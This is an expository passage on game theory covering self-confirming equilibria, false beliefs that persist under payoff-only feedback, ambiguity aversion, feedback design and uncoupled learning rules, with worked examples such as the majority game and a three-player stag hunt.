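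Suppose the gang actually leaves absentees alone half the time, at random, but the member considers only two possibilities, a quarter of the time and two thirds. If he regularly stays at home, the divergence is about 0.14 for a quarter and 0.06 for two thirds, so he settles on two thirds. He then expects an average payoff of 2 from staying at home but gets 1.5. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one, because his experience contradicts his belief. He keeps the belief because the only alternative he considers fits his experience even worse.

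If he had initially believed in a quarter, he would have expected only 0.75 from staying at home and would have joined in. His feedback would then have fitted both of his models perfectly. So feedback can confirm an agent's belief even when the true model is not among those he considers.

### How inactive players get stuck

In the network games of Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2023), in *Learning and selfconfirming equilibria in network games*, some players can infer everything they need from their payoffs and others can infer nothing. The main example is a social network such as Twitter, where each user chooses a level of activity *a* ≥ 0. A user's payoff is

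*v* = α*a* − ½*a*² + *ax*,

where α > 0 measures how much the user enjoys being active alone. The quantity *x* is the sum of the other users' activity levels, each multiplied by the strength of that user's effect on this one, which can be positive or negative. The best choice is *a* = α + *x* if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Users see only their own payoffs. Each knows how its payoff depends on *a* and *x*, but need not know where *x* comes from. An active user can calculate *x* = *v*/*a* − α + ½*a*. For example, a user with α = 0.1 who chose 0.125 and got 0.0078125 can work out that *x* was 0.025. An inactive user gets 0 whatever *x* is, so it learns nothing about *x*.

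An active user who has settled down is therefore right about *x* and chooses the true best reply. The user may still be wrong about which other users affect it, how strongly, or what they do. Battigalli and colleagues call beliefs about *x* "shallow" and beliefs about the network and the other users' actions "deep". A user who doesn't know that *x* depends on anyone else has no deep beliefs but still makes the best choice.

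An inactive user can be wrong about *x* itself. If it believes *x* is at most −α, it stays inactive and so never gets the feedback that would correct this belief. This is called an inactivity trap. In one four-player example, every α is 0.1 and every link has a strength of 0.2 or −0.2. The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which everyone is active, but 16 self-confirming equilibria, one for each possible set of active players.

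A player can get stuck with a false belief by drawing a correct conclusion that later goes out of date. In the model, an active player assumes that *x* will be the same as in the last round, and an inactive player keeps its old belief. The only negative links in the example run from players 2 and 4 to player 3. Suppose that players 2 and 4 start out too optimistic and their activity levels add up to 0.6. Player 3 correctly infers that *x* is −0.12 and becomes inactive, so it keeps that belief even if *x* later changes.

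The other three then settle, player 2 at 0.15 and players 1 and 4 at 0.125 each. The effect on player 3 is now only −0.2 × 0.275 = −0.055, so its best choice would be 0.045. It stays at 0 because it believes *x* is still −0.12. Players 2 and 4 are also worse off, since activity by player 3 would have helped them both. In one of the paper's simulations, player 3 is active at first, drops out after two rounds and never returns. With different starting beliefs, the same game reaches the Nash equilibrium.

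Small changes in player 3's belief would not get it out of the trap, because it would still prefer to do nothing. Making it active for a while might get it out. The paper suggests that platforms understand this, since many of them send inactive users emails about what is happening on the site.

The results for active players depend on the payoff formula. Suppose every user also gets a benefit *y* from the total activity of the others, whether or not it is active. An active user then sees only the sum *ax* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are both unknown. If it believes the values are *x̂* and *ŷ*, its feedback matches those beliefs whenever *ŷ* − *y* = *a*(*x* − *x̂*). It can overestimate *x* and offset the error by underestimating *y*.

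Active users can then be wrong about their best action. In an example with three users in a line, the Nash equilibrium has activity levels between 0.13 and 0.15. If each user thinks it is linked to both others and overestimates *x* relative to *y*, there is a self-confirming equilibrium with levels above 1.5. When all the effects are positive, a moderate overestimate of *x* can make everyone better off, because users in a Nash equilibrium do less than would be best for the group.

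### Why caution protects familiar actions

The gang member and the inactive user have pessimistic beliefs about actions they don't take. People may also avoid untried actions because they dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The 2015 paper by Battigalli and colleagues shows how this aversion can keep them in a familiar routine. It opens with an Italian proverb that says people who leave an old road know what they are giving up but not what awaits them.

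In the paper's main example, a player has three options. One gives a safe payoff, say 1.25. The other two are guesses about whether an opponent from a large population has picked heads or tails. The low-stakes guess pays 2 if right and 1 if wrong, and the high-stakes guess pays 4 if right and 0 if wrong.

An ordinary expected-payoff maximiser ends up making the high-stakes guess. Whatever probability it gives to heads, the better of its two guesses is worth at least 2. If players settled on the low-stakes guess, their opponents would split evenly between heads and tails, and that guess would be worth only 1.5.

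An extremely ambiguity-averse player judges each option by the worst average payoff consistent with its experience. If it has long played the low-stakes guess, it knows that guess is worth 1.5. It has no experience of the high-stakes guess, where its opponents might all pick the side it doesn't, so it values that guess at 0 and stays where it is. A player that has always taken the safe 1.25 has no experience of either guess. It values the low-stakes guess at 1 and the high-stakes guess at 0, both less than 1.25, so it also stays.

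Milder aversion is modeled with a formula from earlier work. Let *U* be the expected payoff of an action against one possible population of opponents. The player values the action at φ⁻¹(E[φ(*U*)]), where E averages over the populations the player thinks possible and φ is an increasing function. The more sharply φ curves downward, the more the player dislikes ambiguity.

If φ is the square root and the player thinks its opponents are equally likely to all pick heads or all pick tails, the high-stakes guess is worth (½√4 + ½√0)² = 1, less than the 1.5 the player gets from a familiar low-stakes guess. At this level of aversion, the player wouldn't keep choosing the safe option, because an untried low-stakes guess is worth about 1.46 by the same formula.

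The general theorem is that every self-confirming equilibrium remains one if players who observe their own payoffs become more ambiguity averse. A settled player knows the odds of each payoff from its usual action, so greater aversion to ambiguity can lower the value of the alternatives but not of that action.

The result assumes that players cannot commit to a random choice. Someone who let a coin decide the high-stakes guess would get 2 on average, whatever the opponents did. The paper shows that when players can bind themselves in this way, ambiguity aversion adds no new equilibria. Without that commitment, a player whose coin comes up heads still faces a bet on heads at unknown odds, and may prefer to back out.

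### When caution undermines them

An ambiguity-averse player trusts that one of its models is right but doesn't know which, whereas Formenti's players suspect that all their models may be wrong. For each conjecture *q*, such a player considers every other distribution *p* and values an action at the minimum of its expected payoff under *p* plus a penalty *c*(*p*, *q*). The penalty grows as *p* moves away from *q*, and it is smaller for players who are more afraid that their models are wrong.

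One of the thesis's examples is a coordination game in which player 1 picks Up or Down and player 2 picks Left or Right. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | ½, 0 | ½, 1 |

Up with Left and Down with Right are both strict Nash equilibria. Suppose the players have settled on Up and Left, see each other's actions after every round and have correct beliefs. Player 1 then believes that player 2 plays Left with probability 1. Let *r* be the probability of Left under the distribution that player 1 worries about, and let the penalty be λ(1 − *r*)². Player 1 values Up at the minimum of *r* + λ(1 − *r*)² over *r*.

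With λ = 1 the minimum is ¾, at *r* = ½. Down is worth ½ for certain, so player 1 sticks with Up. With λ below ½ the minimum is λ, at *r* = 0, so player 1 prefers Down. Enough fear of being wrong can therefore break up a convention even though both players' beliefs about it are true. This means more caution does not always preserve existing equilibria here, although it does in the 2015 paper.

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly. With λ = 1, player 1 values Up at ¼ and Down at ½ in that equilibrium, so it would be unwilling to play Up. So a Nash equilibrium need not be self-confirming in Formenti's theory.

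These results depend on the kind of penalty. Player 1 abandons Up because it takes seriously the possibility that player 2 will pick Right, which it has never seen. If the penalty is infinite for anything that *q* rules out, as it is with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, every Nash equilibrium without randomisation survives. Formenti also recovers the theorem that greater aversion preserves equilibria, under the assumption that players observe their payoffs and worry only about errors that their feedback could not reveal.

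### Would a patient player experiment?

Most of these models assume that players care only about the current round. The main objection to self-confirming equilibrium is that a patient player would try the other action, since a single trial might lead to better payoffs in all later rounds.

The gang example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose the member assigns probability π to the others always leaving absentees alone and 1 − π to their always beating them. A payoff one round from now is worth δ times the same payoff today, with 0 < δ < 1. Joining in for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). If he stays at home once and then does whatever turned out better, he can expect 3π/(1 − δ) + (1 − π)δ/(1 − δ). The trial is worthwhile if π > (1 − δ)/(3 − δ).

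A gang member who cares only about today leaves only if π, his estimated chance of leaving without a beating, is above one third. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the threshold falls to 1 in 21, and with δ = 0.99 to 1 in 201. A patient member therefore stays only if he is almost certain he would be beaten for leaving.

The inactivity trap is even more fragile. Any positive level of activity would reveal *x* exactly, and player 3 would lose only 0.00025 by choosing 0.01 for one round if its belief were right. It stays inactive because, in the model, it does not care about future rounds.

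In a second 1993 paper, Fudenberg and Levine examined the objection by modelling large populations in which people experiment when young and then stick with what seems best. As lives get longer, behaviour approaches a self-confirming equilibrium, because most people are past the age of experimenting. If people are also very patient, it approaches a Nash equilibrium. Battigalli and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that ambiguity-averse people would stop experimenting sooner, because the actions most worth testing are the ones they most want to avoid.

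Experimentation removes an error about an untried action if the player gives the truth some chance, cares enough about the future and can learn from the trial, and if the others' behaviour doesn't change in the meantime. But any of these conditions can fail. If the gang member is certain of a beating, then π = 0 and no amount of patience makes a trial worthwhile. This is a reason to distinguish doubt from false belief, because patience leads people to test a belief only if they doubt it. A trial may also be too dangerous, or the player may consider only false models and misread the result.

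Sometimes one trial is not enough. In the network game with two unknowns, an active user would need to try two different activity levels to separate *x* from *y*, and the other users would have to keep their activity constant during both trials.

Players who experiment one at a time also cannot learn what would happen if everyone changed together. Someone who tries hunting stag while the rest of the group hunts hare gets nothing, and correctly learns that switching alone is a bad idea. At best, such experiments lead a group to a Nash equilibrium, which may be the worse of two equilibria.

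Other errors survive because they don't affect any payoff the player could get by acting alone. Active users can try every level of activity and still be wrong about who their followers are. A reluctant gang member may discover that nobody punishes absentees and still think the others love violence.

Finally, Fudenberg and Levine's populations are so large that one person's experiment has no effect on what others do later. In a group of three that meets every round, an experiment changes the payoffs of the other two, who may respond by changing their actions. The player who experimented then can't tell from its later payoffs how the other two were behaving before.

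## What changes with a third player

Whether a player can stay wrong about the others depends on how much its payoffs reveal about them, and Battigalli and colleagues provide a general test. For a given action by the player, the test groups together all combinations of the others' actions that give the player the same message. With payoff-only feedback, the message is the player's own payoff. A player who keeps to this action learns how often play falls into each group, but nothing about which combinations occur within a group.

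In the dinner game, every group contains a single combination, so neither person can stay wrong about the other. The same is true of any two-player, two-action game in which each action's payoff depends on what the other player does.

A third player makes ties much harder to avoid. If everyone has two actions, L and R, the other two players have four combinations (LL, LR, RL and RR). To tell them all apart, a player would need four different payoffs for each of its own actions. In a symmetric game, a player's payoff for a given action depends only on how many of the others pick L, so LR and RL always give the same payoff. In a symmetric ten-player game, the nine others have 512 combinations, but a player's payoff for a given action can take at most ten values.

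Battigalli and colleagues call feedback "separable" if a player gets a separate signal about each of the others that depends only on what that person does. They consider this a very strong assumption. The majority game lacks even the weaker property that a player who gets a surprising message can tell who caused it. Suppose Ann picks L every round and earns 0 for a while because Ben and Cara both pick R. If she then earns 1, she knows that at least one of them has moved to L, but not whether it was Ben, Cara or both.

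### A convention that works despite a false belief

Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara all pick L in every round of the majority game. The table sorts Ben's and Cara's combinations by Ann's payoff, with Ben's choice first:

| Ann's choice | Ann earns 1 | Ann earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| L | LL, LR, RL | RR |
| R | LR, RL, RR | LL |

Ann never tries R and always earns 1, so she learns only that Ben and Cara never both pick R. Her experience fits any conjecture *q* with *q*(RR) = 0. Under such a conjecture, her expected payoff is 1 from L and 1 − *q*(LL) from R. If she believes that Ben always picks L and Cara picks R half the time, then *q*(LL) = ½ and her expected payoff from R is ½. L is then strictly her best choice, and as long as she keeps picking it, she will see nothing that changes her mind about Cara. So with three players, a convention can work perfectly even though one player who follows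 it has a false belief about whether the others follow it.

A player who is certain that one partner always picks R has *q*(LL) = 0, so L and R both seem to be worth 1, and she has no reason to prefer L. If she ever picked R, she would earn 0 and discover that both partners had picked L. Ann's milder error is more stable here because it gives her a reason not to try R.

Ann would learn more by trying both letters, though not everything. Suppose the others vary their choices, and over many rounds she earns 0 in 10% of the rounds when she picks L and 30% of the rounds when she picks R. If Ben and Cara behave the same way whatever she does, they both pick R 10% of the time, both pick L 30% of the time, and split the remaining 60%. She now knows that L earns her 0.9 on average and R 0.7, but not who picks R. Even if she assumes that Ben and Cara choose independently, she can work out only that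 one of them picks R about 65% of the time and the other about 15%. She can't tell which is which, but confusing them doesn't lower her payoff, because it would be the same if Ben and Cara swapped choices.

If each player sticks to one letter, false beliefs also cannot keep the group in a two-against-one split, because the lone player earns 0 and can infer from this that both others are playing the other letter. So every self-confirming equilibrium without randomisation in this game is a Nash equilibrium, even though the game does not meet the conditions of Battigalli and colleagues' theorem.

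### A false belief that keeps a player out of the hunt

In the threshold hunt, a similar mistake leaves a player with a much lower payoff. Suppose Ann and Ben hunt stag in every round while Cara takes Hare, wrongly sure that nobody hunts. Ann and Ben earn 3 each and can infer that they are not hunting alone, so they carry on. Cara earns 1 whatever they do, so she cannot tell their four combinations of actions apart, and every conjecture about them fits her payoffs. She thinks Stag would earn her 0, so she prefers Hare.

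This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because Cara would earn 3 by joining the hunt. Hare remains a best choice for her even if she thinks someone might hunt, as long as she puts the chance at one third or less.

Ann may be wrong as well. She knows that at least one of the others hunts, but she could think it is Cara. This mistake doesn't lower her payoff, because she gets the same payoff from hunting with either of them.

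If nobody randomises, the threshold hunt has two Nash equilibria and five self-confirming equilibria. The extra three are the outcomes in which two players hunt and one plays Hare. Hunting alone is not self-confirming, because the hunter would earn 0, learn that nobody else hunts, and switch to Hare.

That also explains why Cara's mistake cannot last in a two-player hunt where Stag earns 3 only if both hunt. Cara still learns nothing from taking Hare, but Ann earns 0, learns that she is hunting alone and stops, which makes Cara's belief that nobody hunts true. The belief can stay false only if someone keeps hunting without Cara, as Ann and Ben do in the three-player game because each makes hunting worthwhile for the other.

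This argument assumes that the same two people always meet. Suppose instead that people still play the two-player hunt, but with a new partner from a large population each round, and that 60% of the population hunts. The hunters meet one another often enough to earn 1.8 on average, so they have no reason to stop. The other 40% take Hare because they believe that fewer than a third of people hunt, and they never learn otherwise because their payoff is always 1.

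*Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of lecture slides on Fudenberg and Levine's work, gives three reasons why self-confirming and Nash equilibria can differ. One is this kind of difference in belief between people in the same role. The other two are that different players may hold inconsistent beliefs about the same opponent, and that a player may think several opponents' choices are correlated.

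### Two players who disagree about a third

If the players in a Nash equilibrium know everyone's actions, any two of them have the same belief about what a third does. In the split hunt, however, Ann may rightly believe that Ben hunts, while Cara wrongly believes that he does not.

*Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) credits Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps with the first example, from 1988, of such mistakes leading to an outcome that no Nash equilibrium could produce. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a version of it. Player 1 can continue or stop. If player 1 continues, player 2 has the same choice. If either of them stops, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which one stopped.

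Suppose players 1 and 2 get 1 each if both continue. If either stops, player 3 chooses between L, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, and R, which does the reverse. Player 1 continues because he expects player 3 to choose R, and player 2 continues because she expects L. Player 3 never gets to move, so neither of them finds out who is wrong. If both knew the true probability ℓ of L, stopping would be worth 3ℓ to player 1 and 3(1 − ℓ) to player 2. These add up to 3, so at least one of them would expect 1.5 or more from stopping and would not continue.

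The players in this example see every action taken, which is more than payoff-only feedback provides. Their disagreement lasts because it concerns a choice that player 3 never makes, whereas Cara and Ann disagree about something Ben does every round. Fudenberg and Kreps (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, modelled people who forecast one another's actions from past frequencies, and found that their beliefs about untried actions can differ indefinitely.

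Dekel and colleagues show that if players 1 and 2 know player 3's preferences, they can both predict player 3's choice when player 3 prefers the same response no matter who stopped. If the better response depends on who stopped, players 1 and 2 can still disagree, because they can have different beliefs about whom player 3 would suspect.

Specialists have found it hard to say exactly when such differences matter. Levine and Fudenberg claimed in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) that a consistency requirement, together with other conditions on beliefs, guarantees a Nash outcome. Kamada found a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) and proved a corrected theorem with a stricter requirement.

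The same problem appears when players have no experience to go on. In *A one-person doxastic characterization of Nash strategies*, Perea (2007) studies what a player must believe to choose a "Nash strategy", an action that is best in some Nash equilibrium, in a game played once without communication. With two players, it is enough that she believes her opponent is rational and right about her beliefs, and believes that the opponent thinks the same about her.

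With three or more players, Perea needs further conditions. One is that a player believes the others have projective beliefs. Ann has projective beliefs if she assumes that Ben shares her view of Cara and that Cara shares her view of Ben. The condition adds nothing in a two-player game, because there is no third player to have a view about.

One of Perea's examples shows what can happen when two players disagree about what the third will do. Action *g* is a best choice for player 3 only if she thinks player 1 might choose *a* and player 2 might choose *e*. Player 1 would choose *a* only if he thought *g* had a probability of at least two thirds. Player 2 would choose *e* only if she thought that another of player 3's actions, *h*, had a probability of at least two thirds. Player 3 can reasonably choose *g* if she believes that player 1 expects *g* and player 2 expects *h*. In a Nash equilibrium,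 players 1 and 2 would have to assign the same probabilities to her actions. The probabilities of *g* and *h* would then add up to at least four thirds, which is impossible, so *g* is not a Nash strategy.

Perea defends projective beliefs as a sensible default for someone who knows little about how others think. They are harder to defend in repeated play where players see only their own payoffs, at least if the players know the rules. Cara knows that she learns nothing about the others' choices from her own payoff when she plays Hare, and that a stag hunter's payoff depends on what the others do. She therefore has no good reason to think that Ann's view of Ben matches her own.

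### When a player thinks the others' choices are linked

A player with two opponents may also believe that the opponents' choices are correlated. Suppose again that everyone in the majority game picks L, so Ann always gets 1. If she thinks that Ben and Cara choose independently, she must believe that at least one of them never picks R, because otherwise both would sometimes pick R and she would get 0. But if she thinks they coordinate, she can believe that each of them picks R in 30% of rounds and that they never do so in the same round. If they chose independently at that rate, she would get 0 in 9% of rounds.

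Beliefs like this can create new equilibria. Suppose Ann always picks L, Cara always picks R, and Ben tosses a coin each round. Ann earns 1 half the time. She would earn 1 every time if she picked R, as Cara does. But suppose she believes that Ben and Cara always match each other, on L in half the rounds and on R in the other half. This belief fits her payoffs and implies that R would also earn her ½ on average, so she sees no reason to switch. Cara can make the same mistake about Ann and Ben. Ben earns 1 whatever he does.

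Ann would not stay on L here if she believed that Ben and Cara chose independently. If they did, and were both on R half the time, they could both be on L in at most about 9% of rounds, so R would look much better to her. The example is fragile because Ann and Cara each see the two letters as exactly equally good, and because a modest number of rounds on the other letter would reveal the mistake.

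In the threshold hunt, correlated beliefs are more natural and more robust. Cara might reason that Ann and Ben have probably settled on the same action by now. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that both take Hare and a 30% chance that both hunt, Stag is worth 0.9 to her and she stays with Hare. If she instead thought that each hunts independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one hunter would be 51%. Stag would then be worth 1.53, and she would join the hunt.

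Fudenberg and Kamada give a general reason to allow such beliefs. If a player knows that others have been playing a coordination game but has not seen their choices, it would be odd to require her to treat those choices as independent. Many models still assume independence. In *Learning to play Bayesian games*, Dekel and colleagues leave out correlated conjectures for simplicity, which would exclude Cara's reasoning.

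### What reasoning can correct

A player who cannot observe the others may still be able to work out what they are doing. Fudenberg and Kamada illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses In or Out. If she chooses Out, she always gets 0 and, as with Hare, learns nothing about anyone else. Players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails. Player 2 wins 1 from player 3 if they match and loses 1 to player 3 if they don't. If player 1 chooses In, she gets whatever player 2 gets, plus 0.1.

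If players 2 and 3 play only when player 1 comes in, she may stay out for ever because she fears that player 2 would lose. Players 2 and 3 have had no chance to learn, so she can't assume they would play well. But suppose they play every round, whether or not she comes in, and see the results. If she knows this and believes their behaviour has settled, she can infer that they have reached the only equilibrium of their game, in which both randomise evenly. Coming in is then worth 0.1 to her on average, so she should do it.

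The same kind of reasoning would correct Ann's mistake in the majority game. A partner who kept picking R against two Ls would earn 0 and switch. So once play has settled, Ben and Cara must be picking the same letter, and Ann's payoff of 1 rules out both picking R.

Careful reasoning removes the harmless error, but it would not correct Cara's error in the hunt, which lowers her payoff by 2 in every round. While she takes Hare, Ann and Ben face a two-player hunt in which they could settle on both hunting or on both taking Hare. Cara's belief that nobody hunts matches the second possibility, so she can hold it even if she assumes that Ann and Ben are perfectly rational.

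### Two players can be enough, and three may not be

A false belief about a partner's actions can also survive in a two-player game if certain payoffs are tied. In one version of the volunteer's dilemma, two neighbours each decide whether to report a broken streetlight, and the council repairs it if at least one of them reports it. A working light is worth 1 to each neighbour, and the time and trouble of reporting lowers a neighbour's payoff by ⅓.

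A neighbour who reports gets ⅔ whatever the other does. A neighbour who doesn't report gets 1 if the other does and 0 otherwise. Without randomisation, the only Nash equilibria are the two in which exactly one neighbour reports. But both might report every broken light for years, each sure that the other never does. Each gets the ⅔ she expected, though she could have had 1 by not reporting while the other reported.

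Adding a third player does not always allow such a mistake. In Guala's button game, anyone who earns tokens knows that both of the others matched her choice. A player who earns nothing learns less. If two players are on red and the third is on blue, and each sees only her own payoffs, the third learns only that the others are not both on blue. If she is certain that one is on red and the other on blue, she thinks neither colour can win and has no reason to switch. This too is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, and she would switch if she had the slightest suspicion that both of the others were on red.

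The number of players affects how many combinations of actions give the same payoff, and whoever controls the feedback can create similar ties on purpose. Koessler and Pahlke (2025), in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, study a designer who decides what players learn about earlier rounds. The players judge each action by the worst case that fits what they have been told.

One of their examples has ten potential volunteers, and each person who volunteers fails half the time, as if half of all streetlight reports got lost. With a cost of ⅓, the Nash equilibria without randomisation have one volunteer, because a second would raise the chance of a repair only from ½ to ¾, but the group as a whole would do best with four.

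The designer can keep four of the ten players volunteering by telling everyone only whether at least one person volunteers. Each of the four then fears that she is the only one, in which case her report adds ½ to the chance of a repair and is worth making. The other six know that someone is volunteering, but in their worst case only one person is, so another report would add just ¼, which is too little to be worth making. The ten players' combined payoff rises from about 4.7 to about 8.

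This result holds only if players do not see their own payoffs over many rounds. With four volunteers, the council repairs the light 15 times out of 16, and a volunteer who kept track would realise that she was not alone. When volunteers never fail and the good requires a fixed minimum number of them, extra volunteers do not change anyone's chance of getting it. Koessler and Pahlke show that too many people can then volunteer even if they observe their payoffs. For example, if two out of three people are enough, all three may volunteer, each believing that only one of the others does and that her help is essential.

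The players' pessimism also matters. In a variant of the ten-player example, the four volunteers know that the other six stay out but learn nothing about one another. If they consider both the best and worst cases, all four keep volunteering only if they give the worst case a weight of at least 13/21, or about 62%.

Coarse feedback can also determine who volunteers. If one reliable volunteer is enough, the designer can tell one player nothing and the rest everything. The uninformed player volunteers because she fears nobody else will. The others see her volunteer, so they don't, which makes her fear correct.

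## How learners that see only their own payoffs reach a convention

Self-confirming equilibrium describes where play can settle, but not how players get there. Players who see only their own payoffs cannot imitate one another, and if they do not know the rules of the game, they cannot reason about one another either. They can still try actions and keep the ones that give good payoffs. Several simple learning rules of this kind bring groups to an equilibrium, even when the players do not know they are in a game.

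### What uncoupled learning can and cannot do

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if the way each player adjusts its strategy does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. An uncoupled learner may still see everything the other players do, whereas a completely uncoupled learner sees only its own past actions and payoffs. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret Testing*, used the term "radically uncoupled" for much the same idea.

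Young describes a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2006. A player repeats its action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply to the others'. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once all three players in a majority game have picked L twice in a row, they will pick L forever. The rule is uncoupled because it doesn't use the other players' payoffs, but it is not completely uncoupled because a player has to see what the others did.

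Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied deterministic processes in which players' strategies change smoothly over time. Each player's rate of change depends only on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, so the process is uncoupled. They proved that no such process converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses a game in which player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, player 2 the opposite of player 3, and player 3 the opposite of player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three play each of their two actions with probability 0.5. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability for one action to, say, 0.51, and leaves the other two players at 0.5. A process that always converges must let player 1 stay at 0.51 in the changed game. But player 1's rule ignores player 3's payoffs,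 so player 1 must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where the equilibrium requires 0.5.

The same argument applies to the other two players, so no player corrects its own deviations. The matrix describing the process near equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore cannot all have the negative real parts that stability requires.

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the theorem leaves other results possible: some uncoupled processes converge to correlated equilibria, others converge to Nash equilibria in special families of games, and others stay close to Nash equilibrium most of the time without ever converging. Conventions are also easier to reach than the equilibrium in the proof. Most are strict equilibria, so a player who deviates alone has a reason to return to the convention.

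Randomness and memory also help learners reach a convention. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) reviews the results for play in separate rounds. Uncoupled rules that react only to the current round cannot guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium in general, but rules that recall two rounds can. Completely uncoupled rules are more limited. Yakov Babichenko showed that none can lead to pure equilibria in almost all the games that have them, though some lead to approximate equilibria. General theorems about these rules therefore tend to guarantee only that players will be in equilibrium nearly all the time.

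Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study smooth processes in which each player keeps extra variables besides its current strategy, such as a forecast of its payoffs. They show that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability, at least one such process will converge to it from nearby. One version needs only the payoffs that players actually receive. But no single process works for every game, because there are pairs of games where any process that learns the equilibrium of one will fail in the other.

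These results are more a response to the 2003 theorem than an explanation of conventions. In the dinner game, the equilibrium of this type has both people tossing coins and meeting half the time, which is the outcome a convention avoids.

### Trial and error

Under the simplest completely uncoupled rule, a player tries a different action in each round with a small probability ε and adopts it only if the player's own payoff goes up. Lecture slides from Brookings (2016) include a theorem by Marden, Young, Arslan and Shamma that if everyone uses this rule in a weakly acyclic game, the players will be in a Nash equilibrium for at least any chosen share of the time below 100%, provided ε is small enough. A game is weakly acyclic if players can get from any combination of actions to a pure Nash equilibrium by switching to best replies one at a time.

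The majority game and the threshold hunt both qualify. Suppose Ann and Ben are playing L, and Cara is playing R and earning 0. With ε = 0.01, Cara will try L after about 100 rounds, earn 1 and stay. If Ann tries R in the meantime, she matches Cara but still earns only 1, so she goes back to L. The letter that two players happen to start with will almost always become the convention.

A player's payoff can also change because of what somebody else does. Young's interactive trial and error learning allows for this by giving each player a mood, along with a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff that record what it usually does and gets. The four moods work as follows:

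- A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε it tries another. If the trial pays more than the benchmark, the new action and payoff become its benchmarks. If its payoff changes when it has not experimented, it becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall.
- A hopeful player repeats its benchmark action. If its payoff is still above the benchmark, it becomes content and raises the benchmark to match. If the payoff is back at the benchmark it becomes content again, and if it is now below the benchmark it becomes watchful.
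- A watchful player also repeats its benchmark action. It becomes discontent if its payoff is still too low, content if the payoff has recovered, and hopeful if the payoff now exceeds the benchmark.
- A discontent player picks an action at random in every round. Each time, there is some chance that it becomes content and takes its latest action and payoff as its new benchmarks.

Moods depend on changes in payoff, not its level. Young compares this to the story of a rabbi who told an unhappy peasant to keep a goat in his house. The peasant was delighted when the rabbi later let him take it out.

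Suppose all three majority-game players are content with L and a payoff of 1, and Ben and Cara happen to try R in the same round. They match each other and earn 1, no better than before, so they return to L. Ann earns 0 and becomes watchful, but she plays L for another round, earns 1 and is content again. Because she waits a round before searching, the coincidence doesn't break up the convention. If Ben and Cara had stayed on R, she would have earned 0 a second time and started searching.

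Young proved that if everyone uses this rule and ε is small enough, players spend nearly all their time in a pure Nash equilibrium. When the players are not in equilibrium, one successful experiment is enough to change somebody's benchmarks, and the chance of that in any round is of order ε. In equilibrium, changing anyone's benchmarks takes at least two experiments at nearly the same time, which has a chance of order ε². With ε = 0.01, the group is very roughly a hundred times as likely to leave a given non-equilibrium state as to leave an equilibrium.

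The theorem requires the game to have a pure equilibrium and to be interdependent, which means that any group of players, short of all of them, can always change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing what it does. The dinner game is interdependent, but the majority game is not, because when all three players are on L, Cara can switch to R without changing Ann's or Ben's payoff. The threshold hunt isn't interdependent either, because a player who takes Hare gets the same payoff whatever the others do.

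These same ties allow a player to stay wrong about the others. If Cara's switch leaves Ann's payoff unchanged, it also cannot prompt Ann to search for something better. Young's rule may still work in these games, since the odd one out in the majority game needs only one lucky experiment, but his theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem about simple experimentation does cover these games.

Neither theorem shows which equilibrium a group will reach. In *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, Pradelski and Young adapted the rule to favour the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. They built on log-linear learning, in which the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its payoff. In their version, a discontent player becomes content with probability ε^F, where F falls as its current payoff rises. A content player adopts a successful experiment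 with probability ε^G, where G falls as the gain rises. As ε shrinks, players become far more likely to settle on high payoffs than on low ones.

In generic games with at least one pure equilibrium, this rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. "Generic" roughly means having no coincidental ties between payoffs. If a game has no pure equilibrium, the time a group spends in each state depends on the players' total payoff there and on the most any one of them could gain by deviating. All-Stag has a total payoff of 9 and all-Hare 3, so the rule would favour stag hunting if every player's payoff depended at least slightly on what each of the others did. But the hunt as defined has too many ties for the theorem to apply.

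### Two simpler rules

Some learning rules are simpler, such as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats an action that earned a payoff and changes one that did not. *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error* (Skyrms, 2014) compares two others.

Under probe and adjust, a player usually repeats its last action but occasionally tries one at random. It keeps the new action if the payoff is higher, goes back if the payoff is lower, and tosses a coin if the two payoffs are equal. Suppose three majority-game players are split two to one between L and R, and one player at a time, chosen at random, tries the other letter. In a third of the trials, the player is the odd one out, who joins the pair permanently. In another third, a member of the pair tries the other letter, gets the same payoff and keeps the new letter after the coin toss, so the majority changes sides. The group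 needs three trials on average to become unanimous, and it ends up on the original majority's letter two times out of three.

In the threshold hunt, players who begin at random and use this rule reach all-Stag three times out of four. When Ann and Ben hunt and Cara takes Hare, Cara's first trial of Stag earns her 3, so she joins them. A player who wrongly believed that nobody else hunted could keep taking Hare forever, but one with no beliefs about the others switches after trying Stag once. Trying Stag one player at a time still does not help a group that starts with everyone on Hare.

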